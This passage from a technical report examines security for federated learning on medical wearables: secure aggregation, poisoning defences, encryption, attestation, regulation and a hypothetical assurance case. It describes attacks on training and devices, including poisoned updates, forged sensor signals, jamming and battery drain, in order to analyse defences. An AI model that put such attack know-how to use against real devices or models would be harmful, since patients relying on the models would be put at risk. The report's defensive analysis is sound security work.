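If C's phone loses its connection before sending its value, the server gets a total of 18 instead of 12, the true total for A and B. The extra 6 comes from the masks they share with C, which no longer cancel. With real masks, every weight would come out as a random number, and the whole round would be useless.

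*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) uses secret sharing to handle clients that drop out. Before the round, each client splits its secrets into shares and gives one to each of the other clients. With three clients, A, B and C, C could share the number 4 by choosing a random line that equals 4 at x = 0, such as 4 + 3x, and giving A the point at x = 1, which is 7, and B the point at x = 2, which is 10. The two points together determine the line, and so the secret, but one point alone fits every possible secret. If C drops out, A and B send their shares to the server, which rebuilds C's masks and subtracts them from the total.

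This creates a new danger if C was only slow. Once the server knows C's masks, it can turn C's late value of 3 back into 9. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client in the 2017 protocol therefore adds a second, private mask. Suppose the private masks are 6 for A, 1 for B and 8 for C, so the clients send 18, 7 and 11. If C's value is late, the others help the server remove A and B's private masks and the masks they share with C:

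$$18 + 7 - (6 + 1) - (4 + 2) = 12$$

If C's masked value of 11 then arrives, the server can remove only the shared masks, which leaves 17 instead of C's true value of 9. For each client, the others reveal either the private mask or the shared masks, but never both. Bonawitz and colleagues proved that this keeps the updates private even if any group of clients drops out at any time.

A dishonest server may still abuse the recovery step. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a related design in which the server could falsely list honest helpers as having dropped out. To defend against this, each helper checks that the list isn't too long.

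Recovering from dropouts adds traffic and computation. An earlier version of the protocol, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, tolerates the loss of up to a third of users. With 1,024 users and about a million 16-bit values each, it sends 1.73 times as much data as training without protection. The proportional increase would probably be larger for a small health model, because the keys and shares take up the same space however few weights the model has.

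The work also grows with the number of clients. With 100 phones, each phone must generate 99 masks as long as the model. For a model with 100,000 weights, that is 9.9 million random numbers per phone in every round. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a successor in which each client's work grows much more slowly. Lost connections add to the running time, and *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) found that it rises quickly with the dropout rate.

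*One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (Emmaka and Tran, 2025) describes a protocol meant to simplify secure aggregation for small connected devices. After a one-time setup, each client sends a single message per round and doesn't have to stay online for later steps. The protocol combines masks with homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With 50 simulated clients and 8,192 values, a client's cryptography took 432 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with several gigabytes of memory.

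The protected message was 787 kilobytes, about 12 times the size of the unprotected data. That ratio assumes 64 bits per value, as Emmaka and Tran do. If the unprotected data were stored as ordinary 32-bit weights, the message would be about 24 times as large as the data. It wouldn't fit in the 256 kilobytes of memory on Gräfe and colleagues' chips, although a chip might be able to produce and send it in pieces.

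The one-shot protocol also doesn't handle dropouts. Emmaka and Tran tested it with no dropouts and left recovery to future work, suggesting the secret sharing used in the 2017 protocol. Without recovery, a round fails if even one phone drops out. If each of 50 phones had a 2% chance of dropping out, only 36% of rounds would succeed.

### Hidden updates can also hide poison

Suppose C is malicious and replaces its 9 with 900. The server receives a total of 912 and can't tell which client caused the jump, or whether anyone cheated. The median, Krum and most poisoning detectors need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The server also can't check the number of heartbeats a phone reports, because each phone multiplies its update by that number before masking it.

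A client can prove that its update stays within agreed limits without revealing the update. It first sends a commitment, which keeps the update hidden but prevents the client from changing it later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update is within the limits and reveals nothing else about it. The server rejects clients whose proofs fail.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) combines such proofs with secure aggregation. In its tests, each value in an update had to be a whole number between −6 and 6, and the length of the whole update could not exceed 512. Restricting updates to so few values can lose small adjustments to the weights.

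Generating the proofs on one core of an Apple M4, a fast laptop processor, took about 1 second for roughly 1,000 values and 15 seconds for 16,000. A model the size of Cardio-FL's, with 5,575 weights, would probably take up to 7.5 seconds, which is the time for 8,000 values. A watch would take much longer. The table shows how long the messages would take to send at 100 kilobits per second.

| Content | Size | Sending time |
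|---|---|---|
| 8,192 weights at 32 bits, unprotected | 33 KB | 2.6 s |
| 8,192 values, one-shot protocol | 787 KB | 63 s |
| About 16,000 weights at 32 bits, unprotected | 65 KB | 5.2 s |
| About 16,000 values, Armadillo | 660 KB | 53 s |

Armadillo needs only three exchanges between server and clients per round, while an earlier system with the same protection needs 9 to 13. Every exchange is another chance for a phone to drop out. If 1% of the remaining phones drop out at each of 20 steps, about 18% will have dropped out by the end. In Ma and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 clients, the server could stop waiting after 12 seconds per exchange with Armadillo, but had to wait 22.5 to 25.5 seconds with the earlier system to avoid losing too many clients.

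The proofs limit an attacker's influence but do not remove it. If every value must lie between −1 and 1, one malicious client among 100 can shift a weight in the average by at most 0.02. Thirty clients compromised through the same flaw could shift it by up to 0.6. A false update within the limits still passes, and the proof does not verify the readings behind it.

An attacker could also try to submit several updates in one round. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes group signatures, which show that an update comes from an enrolled client without identifying the client. They also reveal if the same client signs twice, but they don't stop someone from enrolling under several identities.

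In *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding method. Each client masks its full update but also sends an unmasked summary of 1,024 numbers, which the server compares with the other clients' summaries. A client whose summary points in an unusual direction loses influence in later rounds. In August 2026 the researchers reported that a Raspberry Pi 4 took 3.22 seconds per round, including 0.12 seconds for masking, compared with 3.13 seconds without protection.

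Those results come from training a 119,812-weight model to recognise attacks in hospital network traffic, not on patients' signals. The unprotected upload took 0.21 seconds, which implies a connection of about 18 megabits per second, 180 times faster than the assumed sensor radio. With protection, the upload time reportedly fell to 0.16 seconds even though the amount of data rose by 9.7%, and the paper doesn't explain why.

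AL-Mashakbah and colleagues acknowledge that the summary can leak information. For a model the size of Cardio-FL's, it would contain nearly one number for every five weights. The server also can't check that the summary matches the masked update, so an attacker could send a poisoned update with a summary of a clean one.

### Encryption for small chips

Secure aggregation protects the update on its way to the server, but the readings still need protection between the sensor and the phone. In August 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Ascon, its standard for encryption on devices with little memory and power, such as medical implants. Ascon repeatedly mixes an internal state of only 320 bits and uses it to encrypt data in 16-byte blocks. It also produces a 16-byte tag, which lets the receiver detect any change to the message.

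The authentication tag nearly doubles the size of a 20-byte reading, so a sensor saves energy by sending many readings together under one tag. The tag adds almost nothing to a 400-kilobyte update. Encrypting the update also takes little time compared with sending it. At 100 processor cycles per byte, a deliberately cautious assumption, a 64 MHz chip would encrypt the update in 0.6 seconds, while sending it takes 32 seconds.

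Measurements of Ascon on a wearable that takes part in federated training are hard to find. The benefit may also be small on many current devices, because BLE already encrypts with AES, an older standard, and many Bluetooth chips have a dedicated circuit for it. A manufacturer would have to add Ascon on top of the Bluetooth connection. Doing so makes most sense when the chip has no AES circuit or the pairing is weak.

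If each device had its own secret key, Ascon would keep an attacker from reading a glucose meter's measurements or impersonating a heart monitor. But the sensor and phone would still need a secure way to agree on that key, which Ascon doesn't provide. Ascon would also protect little if every unit shipped with the same key, as with the Flow headset's built-in credential.

### Proving which software is running

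Remote attestation makes it much harder for an impostor to report a false firmware version. The phone or server sends the sensor a fresh random number so that an impostor can't replay an old answer. The sensor calculates a fingerprint of its software, signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key, and returns the result. The phone or server then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list from the manufacturer.

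Malicious software could forge the answer if it could read the key, so some processors have a protected hardware area that ordinary software can't read or change. Arm's TrustZone provides one on newer small processors, such as the Cortex-M33, but the Cortex-M4 in Gräfe and colleagues' chips lacks it. A software update can't add this hardware to sensors that patients already own.

Attestation needs little radio time because the messages can be shorter than 200 bytes, but the sensor has to read through all its software. At an assumed 100 cycles per byte, a 64 MHz chip would need about 1.6 seconds for one megabyte, which is short enough for a daily check. Published measurements from sensors in federated training are hard to find. A manufacturer would also have to give every unit its own key and keep the list of software fingerprints up to date.

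Attestation checks a device's software only at one moment, and genuine software can still contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit later without changing the stored program. Attestation also reduces privacy, because a signature from a device's own key lets the server link all of one patient's contributions. Group signatures could prevent this.

A protected hardware area on the server could resolve the conflict between hiding updates and inspecting them. Each phone would check the server's attestation and then encrypt its update so that only the program inside the protected area could read it. That program could apply Krum or the median and release only the result. Phones would no longer need to compute masks and proofs, but patients would have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have extracted secrets from several such areas.

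None of these measures stops a false physical signal, such as the pulse forged with a liquid-crystal panel in the laboratory tests. The genuine watch would encrypt the forged pulse and pass attestation. The phone's update could stay within the agreed limits, and secure aggregation would hide it from anyone who might notice an anomaly.

### Attacks that keep patients out of training

An attacker can also stop devices from taking part, for example by draining their batteries. Someone who controlled the server could do this by ordering round after round of training. Wang, Jung and colleagues' chip used 43.8 milliwatts while training, so nonstop training would empty its 320 mAh battery in about 27 hours. A simple defence is for the device to limit its own daily training, or to train only while charging, as McMahan and colleagues expected phones to do.

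A nearby attacker can instead keep the radio busy with connection attempts or requests, like those the QardioARM blood-pressure cuff accepts. If a sensor normally draws an average of 1 milliamp and the attacker raises this to 6, a 320 mAh battery lasts about 2 days instead of 13. Encryption doesn't prevent this drain, because the sensor must spend energy receiving a message before it can reject it. Limiting the number of attempts helps, but a strict limit could also lock out the owner's phone.

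Jamming means drowning out one radio signal with another. Once connected, BLE devices hop between up to 37 channels, which makes a connection harder to jam, but sensors usually announce themselves on only three. A jammer can therefore prevent new connections more easily than it can break existing ones. Even partial jamming slows updates. If it destroys 90% of packets, the device needs ten times as many transmissions by Khan's formula, and a 32-second update takes more than five minutes.

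Secure aggregation can make jamming more damaging. With ordinary averaging, the server carries on without the phones it can't reach. If secure aggregation has no dropout recovery, a jammer can ruin the whole round by cutting off one phone. With the earlier version of Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, the jammer would have to cut off more than a third of the phones to do this, which might be possible if they were all in one hospital ward.

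Devices also drop out without an attacker, because servers usually set a deadline that slow devices miss. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have recent phones that finish in one minute, while the other 20 have old phones that need three. With a two-minute deadline, the model learns nothing from those 20. If their updates for a weight average 3.0 and the others' average 1.0, the combined update is 1.0 instead of 1.4. Adding more patients with the same mix of phones doesn't correct this error.

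The excluded patients are unlikely to be a random sample. People with little money may keep phones for longer, and rural patients may have slower connections. Khan warns that ignoring radio link quality can bias a model towards the sensors with the best links. Those links vary with posture and the sensor's position on the body, so patients who spend much of the day in bed could contribute less. Heavier protection makes this worse, because a proof that takes 15 seconds on a fast laptop could take minutes on an old phone.

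AL-Mashakbah and colleagues tested dropout rates of up to 40% and report that their system kept its accuracy well. But each selected client was equally likely to fail, so the test doesn't show what happens when the same patients' devices drop out every time. An organiser could try to include these patients by extending the deadline, using smaller updates or accepting late ones. Checking whether this works would mean recording how often each group of patients completes a round, which requires some information about who they are.

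### Monitoring devices with federated learning

Hospitals can look for attacks by training an anomaly detector, a model that flags unusual behaviour. Federated training lets them do this without gathering network traffic and patient records in one place. But Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection* that a detector trained this way may work poorly on medical devices.

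Ten clients held the data, eight with records from industrial and other connected devices and two with medical records. All ten took part in each of the 20 training rounds, which used ordinary federated averaging. The model estimated the probability that each record was anomalous and flagged records with a probability of 0.5 or above. Recall is the share of real anomalies that the model flagged.

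| Records | Trained on pooled data | Federated, round 1 | Federated, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.530 |
| Non-medical | 0.992 | 0.977 | 0.917 |
| Medical | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.290 |

By the last round, the federated model missed 7,246 of 15,420 anomalies, compared with 101 for the model trained on pooled data. Its false alarms fell from 484 to 14. The final figures partly reflect when training stopped, because results on medical records varied widely between rounds and were even worse in round 19.

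Given one anomalous and one normal record, the model still assigned the higher anomaly probability to the anomalous one 99.5% of the time, the same as with pooled training. The problem was the fixed threshold. If anomalies score 0.4 and normal records 0.1, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 misses every anomaly.

Robalino-Díaz and colleagues therefore recalibrated the probabilities, which raised recall on medical records to 0.990. That figure overstates the recovery, because 95% of the medical test records were anomalous and a detector could score well by flagging nearly everything. Balanced accuracy, which weights anomalous and normal records equally, was only 0.607, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the recalibrated model also flagged about 78% of normal medical records. The perfect recall in round 1 is also misleading, since the other scores for that round match those of a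 model that flags every medical record.

It is also unclear how well the medical data represent attacks. They combine device traffic with patient-monitoring alerts, and blood oxygen influenced the model's decisions most, so some "anomalies" may be sick patients rather than hacked devices. The model's inputs also include the proportion of anomalous events in each record. If the researchers calculated this from the labels, the inputs contained part of the answer.

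A federated attack detector can stay accurate when data differ between clients. *Fed-DTCN* separates patterns that all clients share from those specific to each one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed near 96% on known attacks even when the mix of labels differed sharply between clients. The test used connected devices in general, so it doesn't show that the method would work on hospital monitors.

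An attacker can also poison the detector. In AL-Mashakbah and colleagues' tests, 30% of the gateways relabelled attacks as harmless traffic. Accuracy fell from 98.65% to 82.14% with ordinary averaging, while their own system reached 97.06%. Because 80% of the test traffic was harmless, 82.14% is only about two percentage points better than a detector that never raised an alarm.

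## What regulators and standards ask for, and how assurance could be shown

Regulators in the United States and Europe require manufacturers to secure connected medical devices, but none of their main texts sets specific requirements for a device that acts as a client in federated training. Manufacturers have to work out what is expected from general rules on device security, personal data and changes to AI software. Some of those rules are binding and others are only recommendations, and many consumer wearables fall outside the strictest ones.

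### What US law requires of a connected device

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding requirements for "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Under FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a Bluetooth Low Energy radio or a USB port counts as able to connect to the internet. A chest monitor that communicates only with its owner's phone is therefore a cyber device.

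A manufacturer that wants to sell such a device must give FDA:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities once the device is on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- a software bill of materials, which lists every software component in the device, including those from other suppliers.

The manufacturer must also release patches as soon as possible for flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks, and on a regular schedule for other unacceptable flaws. The manufacturer has to justify that schedule. The law does not set a number of days for either kind of flaw.

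FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that these duties don't apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023. An older device comes under the law only when its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new review. A monitor sold in 2021 and never significantly changed can therefore stay in use without meeting section 524B, and a phone could still train a model on its readings.

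The rest of the guidance is not binding. FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer can choose another method that satisfies the law. The February 2026 date makes the guidance look newer than it is. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that the agency reissued it to update references from its old quality rules to the new ones.

### From a threat model to a patch

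A threat model sets out the parts of a system, what an attacker could do to each, and what would prevent it. The FDA recommends that it cover the whole system, including update servers and suppliers. It also recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The threat model for a training client would have to include the training server.

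FDA recommends that the documentation connect each threat to its countermeasure and test. For example, one entry might cover a fake heart monitor that sends false heartbeat data over the radio link, and the phone then trains on that data. The countermeasure is to authenticate the monitor, and the test is to attack the link with a fake one.

FDA also asks manufacturers to describe how they would handle an attack that could harm many patients at once. Its example is a group of bedside monitors that all restart together. A poisoned model would fit the same category because the server sends one model to every user, although FDA doesn't mention this case.

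FDA recommends judging security risks by how easily someone could exploit a flaw. Manufacturers usually judge safety risks partly by how likely they are, but FDA considers this unworkable for attacks because past incidents are a poor guide to future ones. By FDA's standard, a manufacturer couldn't dismiss poisoning just because nobody has publicly documented a case in a federated health model.

The software bill of materials should also give each component's level of support and the date that support ends. With complete component lists, manufacturers could have quickly found which of their products had the SweynTooth flaws. The lists are less useful to a training organiser, who also needs to know which version each patient's sensor is running.

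FDA recommends testing with malformed messages, searching the code for built-in passwords and hiring people to try to break in. It says reports should state how independent the testers were and how long they spent testing. A search for built-in passwords might have found the credential shared by every Flow headset. FDA also recommends further tests at regular intervals after release, for example once a year.

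Manufacturers should also record the share of known flaws they have patched, how long each patch took and, as far as they know, how long it took to reach devices in use. If a patch takes 60 days to write and another 120 to reach every monitor, the flaw could affect up to 540 training rounds after its discovery, at three rounds a day.

Two standards give more detailed methods. IEC 81001-5-1 covers security work throughout the life of health software, from design to updates. The FDA lists it as a possible framework for development and says it may meet part of the testing recommendations. ANSI/AAMI SW96 covers how a manufacturer identifies, assesses and controls security risks. It builds on ISO 14971, the standard method for safety risks.

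FDA recommends separate security and safety assessments that inform each other, and cites SW96 for how to connect them. For example, a security team may find that a stranger can repeatedly try to pair with a monitor, so the team proposes locking the monitor after five failed attempts. The safety team should then ask what happens if the lock also shuts out the patient's own phone.

The guidance leaves two gaps that matter for federated training. FDA points out that cryptographic checks can show that data haven't changed but not that they are valid. It recommends checking that values fall within safe limits, but a forged pulse of 66 beats per minute would pass. FDA also generally doesn't treat a leak of health information as directly affecting safety, and leaves patient privacy to other laws. A device could therefore follow all of FDA's security recommendations while its training updates reveal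 a patient's diagnosis.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C of the same Act, FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which authorises specified changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write one for AI software, and the current version dates from August 2025.

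The plan describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. It can cover models that people retrain and models that update automatically, although FDA recommends setting clear limits on automatic updates and discussing them with the agency early. The plan should also specify whether every device will get the same new model. Updating a shared federated model would be a global change, while training the final layers on each phone for its own patient would be a local change.

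FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that uses ECG, blood pressure and blood oxygen to warn intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The approved plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original model's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without another review. If the model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan didn't include it.

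A federated programme could fit this scheme by keeping two copies of the model. Phones would train one copy over many rounds without using it to make medical decisions. The manufacturer would then freeze that copy, test it and, if it passed, release it to replace the copy patients rely on. FDA doesn't discuss this arrangement. Without it, every round could count as a change to the device, and the manufacturer might have to run the full set of tests several times a day.

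The section on data would be harder to write. FDA asks how the manufacturer will trace data problems and stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting training data. Staff can open a suspicious recording when data are pooled, but in federated training the recordings stay on patients' phones, and secure aggregation hides even the individual updates. The plan would have to rely on checks that run on the phone and limits on how much each update can affect the model.

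FDA also recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. The manufacturer would therefore need to collect a separate set of recordings, with patients' consent and labels from doctors. Federated training can reduce how much health data is held in one place, but the manufacturer would still need a central test set.

The plan should state that if a test failure is unresolved, the manufacturer will record it and not release the change. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

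### Which rules cover a consumer wearable

In the United States, whether FDA reviews a wearable as a medical device depends largely on what the maker claims it does. FDA's general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, exempts low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle, such as step counters. The revised policy also exempts some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood oxygen, as long as the maker doesn't offer the readings for medical use. If the maker claims that a watch can detect atrial fibrillation, FDA treats that function as a medical device.

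A medical model could therefore be trained on data from sensors that FDA has never reviewed. The agency would still review the finished model and could ask where its training data came from, but section 524B wouldn't require the maker of a wellness tracker to patch the tracker.

The European Union also separates products by intended purpose, but its Cyber Resilience Act covers many products that the medical device rules leave out. The table shows which rules usually apply.

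| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chest monitor sold to detect irregular heart rhythms | FDA device review; section 524B for new submissions | Medical device regulation, and the AI Act if its AI needs an outside assessment |
| Tracker sold for fitness or sleep | Generally no device review | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Smartwatch with a rhythm-detection app | FDA reviews the rhythm function | Medical device regulation for the app; probably the Cyber Resilience Act for the watch |
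| Ordinary phone used as a gateway | FDA reviews medical apps, not the phone | Medical device regulation for medical apps; Cyber Resilience Act for the phone |

The EU's medical device regulation has applied since May 2021. It requires manufacturers to take information security into account when they develop software, and to set minimum protections against unauthorised access.

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that the medical device regulation covers. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The Act classes wearables that monitor health as "important" products, whose makers face stricter rules for proving that they comply. Its main requirements, which take effect on 11 December 2027, include listing a product's software components and providing security updates, normally for at least five years. Until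 then, EU radio equipment rules set basic security requirements for many connected wearables.

An amendment to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Medical devices belong to the second group. A consumer wearable that infers emotions from heart signals could come under the earlier date, because the Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses.

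Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the amendment's full title, which lists the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery regulations as the laws being changed, but not the medical device regulation. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed taking medical devices out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, so manufacturers can't be sure that the 2028 duties will apply to them in their present form.

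Some of those duties would suit federated training well. High-risk systems must have suitable measures against poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. Like FDA's change plans, the Act allows a manufacturer to describe later changes to a learning system in its first assessment, so that those changes don't trigger a new one.

### Official papers on federated learning

Two public bodies have published papers that discuss federated learning directly, but neither paper is binding on manufacturers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes malicious client updates as model poisoning. NIST warns that attackers can design updates to get past robust aggregation, and the simulations of poisoned heart and movement data support this. It also warns that clipping and differential privacy help only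 partly and usually reduce accuracy.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, welcomes federated learning in its 2025 *TechDispatch* paper on the subject because the method reduces the sharing of raw data. It also warns that model updates can reveal personal information and that an organiser will find it harder to check data it can't see. A company therefore can't assume that the EU's general data protection law stops applying once the recordings stay on the phone.

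The AI Act's introductory text mentions training without copying raw data as one way to protect privacy, but it doesn't specify how a manufacturer should authenticate a training client, how much influence one client may have or how much an update may reveal.

### Few studies add protections

Research prototypes seldom fill these gaps. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, published in December 2025, examined 17 studies of mental health from 2021 to 2024. Most added no formal privacy mechanism to federated learning, and none used secure aggregation. The review found only one study with anything like access control, the basic means of keeping unauthorised clients out of training.

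It is harder to tell how many studies encrypted their updates. The review's table of protections lists some kind of encryption for six studies, but according to its text, only two used AES, and homomorphic encryption was only proposed. Another table lists AES for a study that the text describes as having no added protection. The table of protections also lists differential privacy for two studies but omits a third that added noise.

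The reviewers' selection may make the field look more careful than it is. They scored each study out of 10 on five questions, two of which concerned privacy or security, and kept those with at least 7 points. A study that scored zero on both of those questions could get no more than 6, so the review excluded studies that ignored privacy and security entirely. But these were research projects on mental health, and none included a prospective trial in routine care, so they can't show what a company would do before selling a product.

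The shortfall may exist partly because few federated software platforms offer stronger defences. The reviewers also blame the common assumption that keeping data on the device is enough protection.

### An assurance case for training on home ECGs

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The FDA doesn't require one, but its guidance refers to a technical report on security assurance cases for medical devices.

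The following hypothetical case is built from the requirements above, and no regulator has approved its argument. In it, 2,000 patients wear chest monitors at home, and their paired phones train a model that detects irregular heart rhythms. The model has 5,575 weights, as in the Cardio-FL prototype, and every phone takes part in one training round a day for 30 days. The main claim is that retraining keeps the released model acceptably safe and limits what anyone can learn about a participant.

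| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readings come from the patient's own monitor | A separate secret key in each monitor; independent attempts to impersonate one; a record of who received which monitor | Someone else wears the monitor |
| Signals are good enough to train on | Comparison with a hospital ECG at rest and during movement; rejection rates for each patient group | A convincing false signal |
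| No small group can control the model | Proof that the server enforces limits on updates; poisoning tests in which one monitor model fails everywhere | Many small changes in the same direction |
| Updates reveal little about any patient | A differential privacy guarantee for each person over the whole programme; attempts to attack the updates | Repeated training uses up the guarantee |
| The new model is as good as the old one | Tests on separate patients, with results for each group | A hidden backdoor, or a group too small to test |
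| The manufacturer can undo a bad release | A timed rehearsal on real phones; saved earlier models | Phones that stay offline |

The identity claim is the easiest to support. The FDA recommends that a device be able to prove where its readings came from, and that an attacker who breaks into one device should never be able to get the keys of others from it. It warns against using serial numbers as keys because patients may disclose them. Testers could check this by buying several monitors, extracting everything they can from one and trying to impersonate the others.

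The phone's signal-quality check needs to be tested on people. The manufacturer could record volunteers with the home monitor and a hospital ECG at the same time, then count how often the phone rejects good recordings or accepts bad ones. It should report these rates separately by sex, age and type of heart rhythm, to show whether the check works better for some groups than others.

For the claim about control, suppose 200 of the 2,000 patients have an older monitor with a flaw that lets an attacker change both the readings and the phone's update. If the server limits each update to a length of 1 and gives every phone equal weight, replacing all 200 updates can move the average by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per round. The manufacturer would have to show by simulation that 30 rounds of such shifts don't make the model dangerous. A test with 200 randomly chosen phones wouldn't be enough if the older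 monitors mostly belong to patients with one condition.

In a programme this small, the privacy claim requires a lot of noise. If each round has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for each person, simple addition gives a total of 3 after 30 rounds. An attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of non-participants could then correctly identify at most about 20% of participants. With a trusted server and the noise formula used earlier, the noise in each round's average would have a length of about 1.8, while the average update can't be longer than 1. More precise ways of adding up the rounds would cut the noise to about a fifth of that. Even then, the manufacturer would have to show that the model still learns something useful.

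### Testing a release and undoing it

Before release, the manufacturer could run the old and new models on the same recordings from $n$ people with an irregular rhythm. Let $b$ be the number that only the old model detects and $c$ the number that only the new one detects. The change in sensitivity is $(c-b)/n$, and a cautious lower limit for it is roughly

$$\frac{c-b}{n} - 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

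Suppose the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points. Among 1,000 people, the old model detects 25 cases that the new model misses, and the new model detects 20 that the old model misses. The measured loss is 0.5 points and the loss at the lower confidence limit is 1.8 points, so the new model passes.

Suppose 50 of those people have a rare rhythm, and among them the old model alone detects 4 cases and the new model alone detects 1. The measured loss is 6 points, and the lower limit is a loss of about 15. The new model fails for this group, although its overall result looks fine. The group is also too small to give a clear answer. If the two models were equally good but disagreed on 10% of cases, the manufacturer would need about 430 people with the rare rhythm to rule out a loss of 3 points.

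FDA recommends comparing a new model with both the original and the latest version, because small losses can add up. If each release were tested only against its predecessor, every one could pass with sensitivity 1 percentage point lower, and after ten releases sensitivity would have fallen by 10 points.

Passing these tests wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because the manufacturer can't try every possible trigger. It could still add likely ones to the test recordings, such as the electrical noise of each monitor model.

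A manufacturer needs a way to replace a faulty model after releasing it. FDA asks whether a change plan includes criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. But it also advises against allowing older software to replace newer software unless safety makes it absolutely necessary, because an attacker could use an old version to bring back a flaw. One solution is to send out the old weights as a new release. If release 7 is faulty, the manufacturer can sign the weights from release 6 and publish them as release 8, without changing the rest of the app. Phones would still refuse any release numbered lower than the one they have.

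Replacing the released model doesn't repair the copy in training. Suppose false readings began after round 10 and the manufacturer discovers them after round 30. It has to return to the model saved after round 10 and repeat 20 rounds. The server has already received the discarded updates, so they still count towards the total privacy loss, $\varepsilon$, and the repeated rounds raise it from 3 to 5. Under the guarantee, an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate could then identify up to about 99% of participants, instead of 20%. Recovery from poisoning can therefore invalidate the privacy claim unless the manufacturer has planned for repeated rounds.

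### Audit trails on a blockchain

An assurance case depends on records of which devices took part, what the tests found and who approved each release. Some researchers propose keeping such records on a blockchain, a log that several organisations hold in identical copies. Each entry includes a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint and $H$ is a function whose output changes unpredictably when any part of its input changes. If somebody later alters record 12, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match, so the other organisations can detect the change by comparing copies.

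*A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* covers a system for detecting Alzheimer's disease that sends model updates through an encrypted ledger. The reviewers also cite two studies that used blockchain to authenticate participants, but criticise the lack of data on how much computing power blockchain needed. Alruwaili and Moulahi's tamper-resistant log serves a similar purpose.

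A tamper-proof record can still contain false entries, which is the objection to all these designs. For example, a phone might record that it trained on 4,200 genuine heartbeats when an impostor supplied them all. The blockchain would preserve that false statement, and could even make it look more reliable than it would in an ordinary database. FDA's distinction between unchanged data and valid data also applies here.

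A blockchain can still help with disputes about what happened after an entry was made, although it can't show that the testers did their work properly. If a manufacturer claimed that a model had passed its tests before release, a clinic could check that the test report existed by then and had not been changed since. The clinic could also find out which models of monitor contributed to the training rounds before a fault appeared.

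The log should hold cryptographic hashes of model updates, not the updates themselves. Otherwise every organisation with a copy could try to reconstruct patients' data, and nobody could easily delete an update if a patient withdrew. If one company controls every copy, it can rewrite the chain, so the scheme needs independent participants. With only a manufacturer and a few clinics, a signed log that each clinic copies every day would give much of the same protection with less computing.
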